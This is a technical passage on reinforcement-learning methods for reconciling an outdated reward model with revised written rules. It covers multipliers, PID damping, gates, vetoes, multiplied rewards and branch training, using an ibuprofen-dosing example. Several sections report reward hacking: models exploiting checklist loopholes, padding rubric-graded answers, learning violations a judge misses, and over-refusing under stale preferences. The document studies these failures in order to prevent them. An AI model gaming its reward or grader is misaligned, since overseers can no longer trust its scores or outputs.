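Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open model, for three rounds, and the share of replies that human labelers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In the first round, they also compared the multiplier λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did less well than the multiplier. They plotted λ and the averaged cost during that round and describe λ as shrinking once the model met the limit.

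Their small update steps may explain why training stayed stable. At λ = 1, with the average cost 1 above the limit, α = 0.01 raises λ by 1% per update, and the α of 0.04 that they used in later rounds raises it by 4%. Li, Ju and Shroff trained the same base model with an α of 0.5, which raises λ by 65% in the same situation, and with a learning rate for the model about five times higher. They chose these values to make ordinary updating unstable, and it ended with worse safety scores than their own method. They don't report the size or period of any swings.

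These experiments only partly resemble the revised-rules case. The researchers still wanted both goals, and the constraint came from a model of human judgments rather than from written rules. A developer who puts a multiplier on a rule term while an old reward model favors conflicting behavior would face the same delay, but no published run shows how large the swings would be.

### Damping the multiplier

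Stooke and colleagues measured the swings directly, in simulated robots that earned points for reaching goals and ran up costs by touching hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot and were slow to settle in most of the test environments. Their remedy adds two terms:

λ = max( 0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂ )

Δ is how far the cost is over the limit now, I is the running sum of past Δ, and ∂ is how much the cost has risen since the last step. The Δ term (proportional control) lets λ respond at once, without waiting for the sum to build up, and drop as soon as the cost does. The ∂ term (derivative control) acts on a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Engineers call this PID control, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

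On a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term reduced most cost oscillations to the level of background noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and the robot still earned high rewards up to a K_I of about 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one task. A faster ordinary multiplier also shrank the swings, and a fast enough one eliminated them, but the robot then earned less. On one task, a K_I of 0.1 made λ swing between extremes, which left the robot little chance to learn the task.

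In the toy problem, by contrast, the multiplier settles only when it updates more slowly. A developer therefore can't assume that speeding it up or slowing it down is safe, and has to try a few speeds on a short training run.

Li, Ju and Shroff propose a fix they call an optimistic update, which is close to proportional control. In the language-model version, they replace the latest constraint reading g with 2g minus the previous reading, which equals the latest reading plus its most recent change. Over many steps, the readings add up to an integral term, and the changes add up to the current reading, which acts as a proportional term of equal strength. Both terms apply to the logarithm of λ.

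The reported benefit of damping depends on who tuned the baseline. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper on a rival safety method, compared PID control with an ordinary multiplier and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, both had the same task score, but PID had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) and a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

Tuning is harder with several rules at once. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with more than one constraint and found relatively stable behavior only in a narrow range, such as K_I = 0.001. This matters because behavior rules rarely come one at a time. Different medication questions need different weights, and a separate multiplier for each kind of prompt would help, but producing λ with a network makes the swings worse, according to the 2026 paper on multiplier networks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement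 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a rule that estimates disturbances during training and needs less manual tuning, but it was tested on standard control tasks, not language models.

Replacing the old reward model can disrupt a multiplier as well as a fitted weight, because the developer has to rescale λ and every setting of the controller. When Stooke and colleagues scaled a robot's rewards by 0.1 and by 10, learning changed dramatically. It became nearly identical again once they rescaled the cost update to match the size of the reward update.

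Another way to deal with the delay is to retrain the model for each value of λ before moving on to the next, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) do in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. This removes the lag but requires a full round of training for each adjustment.

### Near-ties under GRPO

Even if the written weight never changes, updates can be unsteady when it is close to the value at which answering and declining earn the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so near that value a small grading error can reverse a full-size update. How often this happens depends on how noisy the grader is.

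Suppose w = 2.2 and the old reward model scores refusals at 2. The grader gives answers an average probability of 0.95, and this average varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.04. Answers then score 2.09 on average, 0.09 more than refusals, and this lead has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Refusals therefore score higher in roughly 15% of groups. When a batch has dozens of medication questions, these errors mostly cancel, and updates consistently favor answering. If each batch has only one such question, about one update in seven wrongly favors refusing.

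Grading errors have no regular pattern, so they make behavior jitter, but a multiplier could make it cycle. Without the division, the model's share of answers changes smoothly as λ rises, so some value of λ holds the model at 10% refusals. With the division, a model that writes only two kinds of reply moves toward writing only one kind when λ is just below the value where the two tie, and only the other when λ is just above it. The multiplier would then have to keep crossing the tie, and the refusal rate would overshoot its target in both directions. This prediction follows from the formula, but no published experiment has tested it in a language model.

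### Penalties that come and go

A developer can cause a swing more directly by switching off a rule term once the model obeys it. In the example with w = 3, if the developer removes the rule term and keeps training on the old reward model, the log-odds fall from 2 to −4 and the model answers 2% of the time instead of 88%. Restoring the term reverses the drop.

Baldo and colleagues' system adds and removes penalties automatically, which makes it the closest available test. Every five steps, a model reads 32 recent replies and may write a new penalty for the active list. The system removes a penalty after any step in which no sampled reply triggers it. The reward model stays the same, so whatever drew the model being trained to the behavior is still there after the penalty is removed.

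Behaviors rarely came back under the same name. In 200 steps of training for clinical counseling, the system accepted 20 penalties and reintroduced none. In creative writing, it accepted 15 and reintroduced one, a penalty for excessive length that it added at step 25 and again at step 45. The first version described stories of over 2,000 words with too many scenes, and the second described stories of over 2,500 words with repeated epilogues.

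The retirement rule explains much of this stability. Common behaviors, such as telling patients what they have realized before they say so, became rare but never vanished, so their penalties stayed on the list. If the check covers all 512 replies in a batch, it has less than a 1% chance of missing a behavior that appears in 1% of replies. By the time a penalty does retire, the model almost never writes the behavior, so training rarely has a chance to reward it.

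The count may still miss some returns because the system compares a proposed penalty only with those currently active, so an old behavior could come back under a new title. The counseling run accepted penalties for unrequested explanations of psychology at steps 25, 102 and 177. These may be different habits, or one habit that changed form after training suppressed the previous version.

Developers who revise a medication rule should keep the rule term on for as long as the reward includes the old reward model. Removing the term after the first batch with no violations would be especially risky if few prompts in each batch concern medication.

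### Alternating training stages

Developers sometimes train in stages, for example on the rules first and then on a reward model to improve the style. If the reward model still prefers refusals, the second stage undoes part of the first. The size of this reversal depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. The table continues the same example, with w = 3 and an even start, and assumes that each stage runs until the model stops changing.

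| Stage | Signal used | Chance of answering, penalty tied to the original model | Chance of answering, penalty tied to the previous stage's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old reward model | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | Rule term | 99.8% | 88% |
| 3 | Old reward model | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | Rule term | 99.8% | 98% |

Each stage erases the effect of the one before when the penalty is tied to the original model, but the effects add up when it is tied to the previous stage's model. In the second case, the model answers 88% of the time after two stages, exactly as if it had trained on the combined reward. The swings continue, but behavior shifts slightly further toward the rule each time because the rule's gap is larger. Shorter stages would give smaller swings in both cases.

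No published experiment has alternated an old reward model with new rules in this way. The closest is the three-round training by Dai and colleagues, who tied the penalty to the previous round's model. Before each round, they collected new human comparisons and fitted new reward and cost models, and harmful replies did not become more common again. But every round trained the model on both helpfulness and harm, never on just one.

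## Gates, vetoes and other ways of combining the signals

Whether a developer fixes the weights or lets a multiplier find them, the combined reward is still a sum, and in a sum a large enough old score can outweigh the rule. Other methods restrict that trade. They ignore one signal on some prompts or replies, cancel the reward when a reply breaks a rule, multiply the scores, or train a separate branch of the model on each signal. The ibuprofen question shows how they differ, using the same illustrative scores as before:

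| Reply | Old reward model | Rule feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Half answer | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Full answer | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With a weighted sum and w = 3, the half answer wins.

### Switching between signals

A gate is a condition that decides which signal scores a given prompt or reply. An early example appears in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open chat models. Meta had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and combined them like this:

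R(x, y) = R_safety(x, y) if the prompt has a safety tag or R_safety(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_help(x, y) otherwise

The tag marked prompts that might draw an unsafe reply, and the 0.15 threshold was meant to catch unsafe replies to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe replies scored above it. Meta also standardized the resulting scores to keep training stable and balance them against the KL penalty.

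Choosing between the signals based on the reply can fail badly when one of them is out of date. Suppose a developer uses the rule feature as the reward when it is below 0.5, and the old score otherwise. The refusal then gets 0, and so does the full answer, because its old score is 0. The half answer just clears the threshold and gets the highest reward, 1.5, because the outdated score ranks the replies that pass.

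Choosing the reward by type of prompt avoids this. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models this way in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability, as estimated by a commercial safety judge called Jev, that the reply was harmful. On borderline and general prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the reply was a refusal, and one version added a helpfulness score. With that version, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmBench test fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. The study used no preference reward model, so it doesn't test the approach with an outdated one. The prompts also came from public datasets of harmful, borderline and general requests, whereas a developer would need a classifier to sort real traffic.

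A gate can also switch off a rule term for prompts where the rule shouldn't apply. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on a preference reward model plus scores from written checklists. One checklist penalized content that the user had not asked for. This penalty suits a tightly specified prompt but not "a country road in an Impressionist style", where adding flowers is reasonable. A language model therefore labeled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and that checklist counted only for strict prompts.

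An AI judge compared each trained model's images with those of the untrained model. The gate raised the trained model's win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with one preference reward model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with another. Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the classifier on only 89.5% of the decisions between strict and not strict. The study used a single random seed and reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same prompts it used for the comparison, so small differences mean little.

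### Ignoring the old reward model where the new rules apply

Exclusion is the simplest gate for a revised rule. The rule term alone scores every prompt that the rule covers, and the old reward model scores the rest:

R(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) if the rule covers x, and R_old(x, y) otherwise

On the ibuprofen question, the full answer now has the highest reward at any positive weight. With w = 3, β = 0.5 and equal starting shares, the trained model gives full answers 91% of the time, compared with 34% under the weighted sum. The size of the old score gap no longer matters, so the same weight also works for the sleeping pill question, where the gap is larger.

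Mu and colleagues tested exclusion in one of their Medium runs, using only the rule term on safety-related prompts and keeping the reward model on all others. F1 was 92.7 and refusal style was 74.4%, compared with 94.1 and 76.7% for the run that kept both signals everywhere. The standard errors are about 0.9 for F1 and 2 for refusal style, so neither gap is clearly larger than the noise. The paper also reports slightly more over-refusal without the reward model.

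This test used the helpful-only reward model, which had no outdated safety preferences. It therefore shows that ignoring a reward model that did no harm caused only a small loss, but it doesn't measure the gain from ignoring a harmful one. In a separate experiment with outdated safety data, Mu and colleagues added the rule term to the old reward model and did not try dropping the old model.

F1 and refusal style also don't measure clarity or organization, which excluding the old reward model is most likely to damage. Many of the prompts called only for a brief refusal, which leaves less room for bad writing than a medication answer does. Once every reply in a group gives the dose with a caution, the rule features are nearly equal, and the old reward model is no longer included to score the clearer reply higher.

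GRPO makes this worse by magnifying whatever small differences remain in the grader's probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), on training models to stop producing specified content, describes rounding a refusal classifier's score to two decimal places so that tiny fluctuations don't produce updates.

### Vetoes

Under a veto, a reply that breaks a particular rule gets a fixed low reward, whatever its other scores:

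R(x, y) = F if the reply breaks the rule, and R_old(x, y) otherwise

Setting F to zero may not work, because the old reward model gives the full answer a score of 0 and a vetoed refusal would tie with it. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so F has to be lower than the score of any reply the developer wants to allow. With F = −10, a vetoed refusal scores below the full answer, however high the old reward model scores the refusal.

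The result depends on exactly what the rule forbids. If it forbids only refusing, the half answer passes and wins with its old score of 1.5. If it forbids failing to give the dose, the grader has to turn its probability of 0.6 for the half answer into a yes or a no. A cutoff of 0.5 lets the half answer through, while a cutoff of 0.7 rejects it along with any genuine answer that the grader also gives 0.6.

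The training method in *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses vetoes against replies that exploit loopholes. The ordinary reward is the share of checklist items that a reply satisfies. At each training step, a language model compares the highest-scoring reply with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the reply has exploited a loophole, the language model rewrites the checklist item or adds a rule against the exploit. A reply that breaks one of these added rules gets a reward of zero. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the checklist asked only for "a script", and the model being trained returned Python code. The new rule required a broadcast script.

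The researchers compared the veto with averaging the new rules into the checklist score, using a version of the method that only repairs loopholes. The veto scored 5.3 against 3.4 for averaging on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions. They explain that averaging lets a reply make up for a violation by doing well on other items. With nine ordinary items and one added rule, breaking the rule lowers the reward by only a tenth.

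Ban and colleagues designed a gentler version, the one-sided veto. They had examined 205 failures of their best model and found that it often added garbled text to images, or drifted toward photorealism when the user had asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault and used it to adjust the normalized preference score z:

new z = z − v · max(0, z)

Here v is 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt finds its fault, and 0 otherwise. A faulty image loses any above-average preference score but gets no further penalty, and a faultless image gains nothing. The alternative was to add the absence of faults to the reward as another signal, with the same weight as the others. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, according to the same AI judge:

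| How the detectors entered the reward | Arena preference model | PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did far better than adding the detectors' signal, but no better than leaving the detectors out. With the veto, clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins instead of 3%, so it did change what the model was good at. Ban and colleagues tried only one weight for the added signal, and a smaller one might have done less damage.

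A one-sided veto alone would not settle the ibuprofen conflict. In a large batch that is half refusals and half answers, the normalized old scores are +1 for refusals and −1 for answers. The veto lowers the refusals to 0, which is still above the answers. Adding a normalized rule term with equal weight brings the answers to 0 and the refusals to −1, so the answers score higher. Without the veto, the two signals would cancel.

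### What a veto costs

A grading error in a weighted sum can lower a reply's reward by at most that feature's weight, but a mistaken veto removes the whole reward. Checking whether a reply is complete and accurate, which would catch half answers, was one of the harder tasks for OpenAI's grader. Its largest version was 83% accurate on this check, so it would veto about one good answer in six if it made errors equally often on good and bad answers.

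A very low F has a drawback even when the grader is usually right, because a false veto also affects the other replies in the group. Suppose 16 replies all give the dose, and their old scores have an SD of 1 because some are better written than others. If the grader wrongly vetoes one and its score drops to −10, the group's SD rises to about 2.6. GRPO divides by the SD, so the differences in writing quality among the other replies count for less than half as much.

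*CARE* provides some evidence of the damage. Without the GPT-4.1 reference answers, the method often misjudged what counted as an exploit. Two stronger AI judges both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions when it had the references and with 65.3% when it didn't. The version without references scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from training on the original checklist with no added rules, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 4.4 against 2.0.

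A judge can also let violations through. Lee and colleagues checked Jev against human labels before using it in training. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A veto based on such a judge would rarely punish a good reply, but the model being trained could learn to write the violations that the judge misses.

They then looked for this during training, using another safety model to count the harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. When Jev's probability was the reward on harmful prompts, the rate of such replies fell in all 11 runs, though the drop was statistically clear in only seven. When a yes-or-no verdict replaced the probability, the rate rose in both runs. A veto is also a yes-or-no verdict, but here the verdict was the entire reward on harmful prompts.

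A grader's reliability has to be checked again whenever its supplier updates it. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 labeled replies for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the replies in each dataset, and the new one had nearly the same blind spot, with 29 confident misses.

The other weakness of a veto is that it gives no training signal when every sampled reply breaks the rule. If the starting model answers 1% of medication questions, as in the earlier example, this happens in about 85% of the groups. All 16 replies get F, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on training. This is still better than a weighted sum, which would keep training the model to write better refusals. In a group with exactly one answer, that answer gets a very large advantage of about 3.9. Learning therefore depends on the rare samples that answer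 the question. Training the model to imitate ideal replies first, as Mu and colleagues did, makes such samples more common.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product when it trained GPT-5 on what it calls safe-completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

r = h · s

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows OpenAI's safety rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

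When the reward is the product of a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, a reply with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. When s is above 0, more helpfulness can make up for less safety. A fully safe reply with h = 0.4 scores 0.40, but a borderline reply with s = 0.5 and h = 0.9 scores 0.45. If one factor can only be 0 or 1, it acts purely as a veto. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety and helpfulness score by a format score of this kind, so a garbled reply earns nothing.

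Multiplying the two signals works badly when the old reward model still favors a preference the developer has withdrawn, because a product favors replies that partly satisfy both signals. Dividing the old scores by 2 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying them by the rule feature gives the refusal 1 × 0 = 0, the half answer 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and the full answer 0 × 1 = 0. The vaguer half answer from earlier, with an old score of 0.8 and a rule feature of 0.3, would get 0.12 and also beat the refusal and the full answer, even though no weighted sum could have ranked it first.

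OpenAI avoided this by changing its reward to match its revised rules on illicit behavior, so it did not multiply the new safety score by an old preference for refusing. Earlier models were supposed to refuse anything that resembled a request for instructions for wrongdoing, but the new rules allow general information that gives no real help to a wrongdoer. A partial answer was the behavior OpenAI wanted in this case, and it could score well on both factors.

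To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules compared them on prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower, which fits a score that penalizes serious violations more than minor ones. But the two models differed in their example replies as well as their reward, and no version used a weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

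In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared adding rewards with multiplying them, as baselines for their own method. When they trained a small model for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two baselines scored within 0.01 of each other on all three test sets. On tool calling, the product led to the right format 88% of the time, against 64% for the sum, and to higher accuracy. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, an even smaller model used the right format only 38% of the time with the product, against 77% with the sum. Neither method is reliably better when both goals are still wanted.

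### Training each signal separately

Liang and colleagues argue that adding rewards forces them to compete within a single update. Their method, PRISM, gives each reward its own branch of the model. All the branches share one network, and each has its own short learned prefix that comes after the prompt. An extra negative branch learns to produce replies that do badly on any of the rewards. Writing and training then work as follows:

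1. To choose the next token, each branch produces logits, the raw scores that a language model gives every possible token.
2. The method combines them as z = Σ αₖ · zₖ − γ · z₋, where zₖ comes from the branch for reward k and z₋ from the negative branch. The weights αₖ and γ satisfy Σ αₖ − γ = 1.
3. It samples one token from the combined logits and gives it to every branch, and this repeats until the reply is complete.
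4. Each reward scores the finished replies, and each branch learns only from its own reward. The negative branch updates only its prefix, so it doesn't change the shared network.

The α weights are separate from the individual rewards, so a developer can change them after training. In a tool-calling test, raising the weight on the correctness branch gave the highest accuracy, and raising the weight on the format branch gave the best formatting.

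On helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM averaged 3.41 against 3.26 for the best baseline on one test set, and 5.61 against 5.57 on another. On science questions, it led by 17.8 points with the weakest starting model and by 0.6 points with the strongest. On tool calling, it was ahead on one accuracy measure and slightly behind on another. All the models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and PRISM needs more memory and computing as the number of branches grows, in both training and use.

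PRISM does not resolve a conflict by itself. Liang and colleagues derive what the branches would produce with perfect training, which is each reply's starting probability multiplied by

exp( η · ( Σ αₖ · Rₖ − γ · ψ ) )

Here η sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities, as 1/β did earlier, and ψ is the penalty for doing badly on any reward. Apart from that penalty, the result is the same as a weighted sum with weights αₖ. On the ibuprofen question, the α for the rule still has to be more than twice the α for the old reward model. With separate training, though, the developer could lower the old branch's weight without another training run. That would also reduce whatever the branch contributes to writing quality, and no one has tried it with an outdated reward model.

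Ban and colleagues averaged the learned parameter changes from two finished training runs, one with the one-sided veto and one without detectors. The averaged model won 66.0% of its comparisons, against 63.5% and 64.2% for the two original models. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave 64.4%, so most of the small gain seems to come from combining models that had learned different things. Both runs had the same overall goal, so averaging a model that refuses with one that answers could give quite different results.

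### Choosing a method for a revised rule

The methods need different information from the developer:

| Method | What the developer has to know | Effect of a grading error | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Which prompts the rule covers | Distorts the only signal left on those prompts | Similar prompts can get opposite rewards |
| Veto | Which replies break the rule | Removes all of a good reply's reward, or leaves a loophole | A small change in the grader's probability can cost the whole reward |
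| Product | Whether both signals are still wanted | Scales the reward up or down | The reward changes gradually |
| Separate branches | How much weight each signal deserves | Mostly affects one branch | Behavior depends on the weights chosen at the time of use |

Exclusion suits a rule about a topic, such as medication, because a classifier can usually recognize questions about it. A rule about manner, such as not opening with flattery, applies to every prompt, so exclusion would discard the old reward model completely. A veto suits that kind of rule better if the grader can reliably spot violations. Some developers use several methods at once. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds up several rewards, applies one of them only to sensitive prompts, and sets the total to zero if the model pretends to have looked up a safety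 rule.

At the boundary of a topic, a gate can turn back into a weighted sum. Suppose the classifier recognizes only a share q of the ibuprofen questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the wording. The model being trained sees the prompt but not the classifier's decision, so it learns from the average of the two rewards. Answering beats declining only if

q · w > (1 − q) · 2

With w = 1, the classifier has to recognize more than 67% of the questions, and with w = 3 more than 40%. If it always misses one kind of question, such as those about children's doses, the old reward model alone determines the reward for those questions, and the model almost always declines them, even if the classifier meets these thresholds overall. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, so a developer has to test the classifier separately on each kind of question the revised rule covers.

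## Whether the old reward model must be retrained

Weights, gates and vetoes all leave the old reward model unchanged. A developer who has revised a rule could instead collect new comparisons under that rule and retrain the reward model so that it no longer favors the withdrawn behavior. This takes much longer than editing a rule. Mu and colleagues describe auditing their annotators' work every week and issuing new instructions whenever they found a gap. They also describe how mistakes can force a team to discard data and start collecting again, whereas a better instruction to a grader applies to every reply at once.

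The argument for keeping the old reward model and adding a rule term depends on four premises:

1. The rule term outranks the old preference on every reply that training will reach.
2. The written rules detect every behavior on which the old reward model is wrong.
3. The old reward model's judgment of everything else is worth keeping.
4. Developers can add later revisions in the same way.

Only the claim about ranking has been tested directly, in the OpenAI study. The evidence on the other claims comes from related problems, mainly language models that learn to exploit flaws in their reward.

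### Whether the rule term outranks the old preference

Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness data plus outdated safety data, and also used outdated examples to prepare the starting model. They trained one Medium model against this reward model alone and another against it plus the rule term. They repeated the comparison with a reward model trained on current human safety data and with one trained only on helpfulness data. In each row of the table, the two runs differ only in the rule term.

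| Reward model's training data | Refusal style, no rule term | Refusal style, with rule term | F1, no rule term | F1, with rule term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | 0.0% | 75.2% | 87.7 | 94.2 |
| Helpfulness and current safety data | 93.8% | 83.5% | 85.7 | 93.9 |
| Helpfulness data only | 0.0% | 76.7% | 92.3 | 94.1 |

With the rule term, F1 is almost the same for all three reward models. The rule term overcame the outdated data even though the starting model in those runs gave an ideal brief refusal only 6.7% of the time. Mu and colleagues also report that the rule term made the outdated-data model safer and cut its over-refusals by 10%. In the raw results, the model did not refuse 90.8% of the prompts that deserved an answer, up from 80.1%.

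The rule term did not improve every measure. When it was added to the reward model trained on current human ratings, which already favored refusals in the approved form, the score for refusal style fell by ten points. Pushing the language model to answer more often may also have made its refusals less consistently brief.

F1 also hides an apparent remnant of the old preference. With the outdated reward model and the rule term, the trained model avoided refusing 90.8% of the prompts it should have answered, and 97.9% of its replies contained no disallowed content. With the helpfulness-only reward model and the rule term, both figures were about 94%. The outdated data therefore seems to have left the model slightly more cautious, although the differences are only about two or three standard errors.

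This is the best evidence for keeping an old reward model, but it is narrow. Mu and colleagues do not describe how the old safety rules differed from the current ones, or how often the two signals ranked replies in opposite orders, so the rule term may have overcome a strong conflict or a mild one. The 0% refusal style result doesn't show which, because the helpfulness-only reward model also led to 0%, and it had no safety data that could be outdated.

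The outdated-data runs were also checked only by the automatic evaluation, which uses the same propositions as training. In tests of the Large models, an outside classifier found a much smaller improvement than OpenAI's grader did. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, OpenAI's grader found no disallowed content in 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's replies and 96.0% of the rule-trained model's, a gain of 27 points. With Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in training, the figures were 85.7% and 95.2%, a gain of less than 10 points. The classifier applies its own definition of unsafe content, which may explain some of the gap, but OpenAI's grader probably still overstates the improvement.

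### Replies that appear late in training

A test on prepared replies cannot cover what the model will write after thousands of updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why reward models become less accurate during training. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between replies that the starting model wrote. If it cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, fitting it reduces its errors on such replies and leaves larger errors elsewhere. Once training changes the language model, its replies come from a different distribution. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the original reward model is then generally no longer the best one, even with unlimited labels.

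They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a point on a plane represents a reply. The reward model ranked points accurately near where the system started. As the system moved away, that accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell.

The gap in the old reward model's scores can grow during training, as it did when OpenAI's unit weights failed to preserve refusal style. The reward model's error on an unfamiliar reply also has no upper limit. A similar problem arose with the simulated robot, where many states that broke the rules still earned high reward after patching.

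The penalty for moving away from the starting model gives some protection against errors in the old reward model. Suppose the starting model wrote the ideal reply half the time and a strange, rule-breaking reply once in a million. By the log-odds formula, the strange reply becomes as common as the ideal one only if its combined reward is 13.1β higher. That is 6.6 points at β = 0.5 but only 0.7 points at β = 0.05, the strength that Ackermann and colleagues used. With a weak penalty, a modest error in the old reward model is enough to make the two replies equally common.

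*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a similar risk in simulations. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps a flawed reward fixed and adds a learned correction to it. This has the same structure as an old reward model plus a rule term, except that the correction comes from new comparisons instead of written rules. The simulations started from hand-written reward formulas and involved no language models.

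To test the repaired rewards, they trained new controllers on them for longer than the repair process had. Performance held up in a traffic simulation and improved in a pandemic lockdown simulation, but it eventually deteriorated in a task of giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. They advise training for about as long as the repair process did. For a rule term, the equivalent is to check the error rate on replies from late in a trial run, and to refit the weights if the old preference has started to override the rule again.

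### Whether the rules catch every fault

A rule term corrects only the faults that someone has noticed and written down, and an old reward model may have others that nobody knows about. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Mu and colleagues mark down such replies because their rules for these messages cover this fault, but a developer revising only the medication rule would have no reason to look for it.

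Baldo and colleagues show how many faults of this kind a reward model can have. Their counseling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgments, and they trained one language model on it without penalties. They checked its replies for the 20 undesirable behaviors that their penalty-writing system had identified in a separate run. More than 90% of the replies showed at least one, and the average reply showed more than four. In creative writing, almost every story from the model trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

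The habits also spread to the reasoning that the model wrote before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A developer would have struggled to list such faults in advance, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their system can find a fault only after it appears in replies.

A grader can miss even a fault that the rules cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a checklist of weighted criteria for each question as the whole reward. GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, scored the answers in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, scored them in others. Every 25 updates, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader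 had just begun to credit.

On medical questions, the share of the weak grader's new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The stronger grader's share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of all wrong credits went to replies that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A grader could make the same error with the revised medication rule, which asks for both a dose and a caution.

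Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for faults that a better grader could not fix by comparing the starting model with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged the replies against the checklists, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

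The probable cause is that the checklists mostly rewarded replies for including things. Criteria that did so carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can be misleading or padded. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

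These runs had no preference reward model, so the checklists had to cover every aspect of quality. A rule term for medication needs to cover less, and an old reward model could still give a padded answer a lower score. But the old model might instead score padding higher, and then neither it nor the rule term would discourage padding. A developer can check for this by having people compare replies from before and after training without showing them the rules.

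### Whether the rest of its judgment is worth keeping

The argument for keeping an old reward model is that it can judge qualities that are hard to put into rules. Mu and colleagues give the example of essays, where a rule can forbid slang but can't easily define coherence.

The penalty experiment offers some support. Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks, either with the frozen reward model alone or with the evolving penalties added, a system they call Dynalize. They measured quality on separate benchmarks, MindEval for counseling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for creative writing (0 to 100).

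| Training reward | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, late average | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model plus penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. With them, the benchmark scores were higher both at their peak and late in training. GLM 5.2, a language model, both wrote the penalties and judged the results, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the counseling conversations again. At the end of training, the lead with penalties was 0.45 points under the original judge and 0.46 and 0.64 under the other two.

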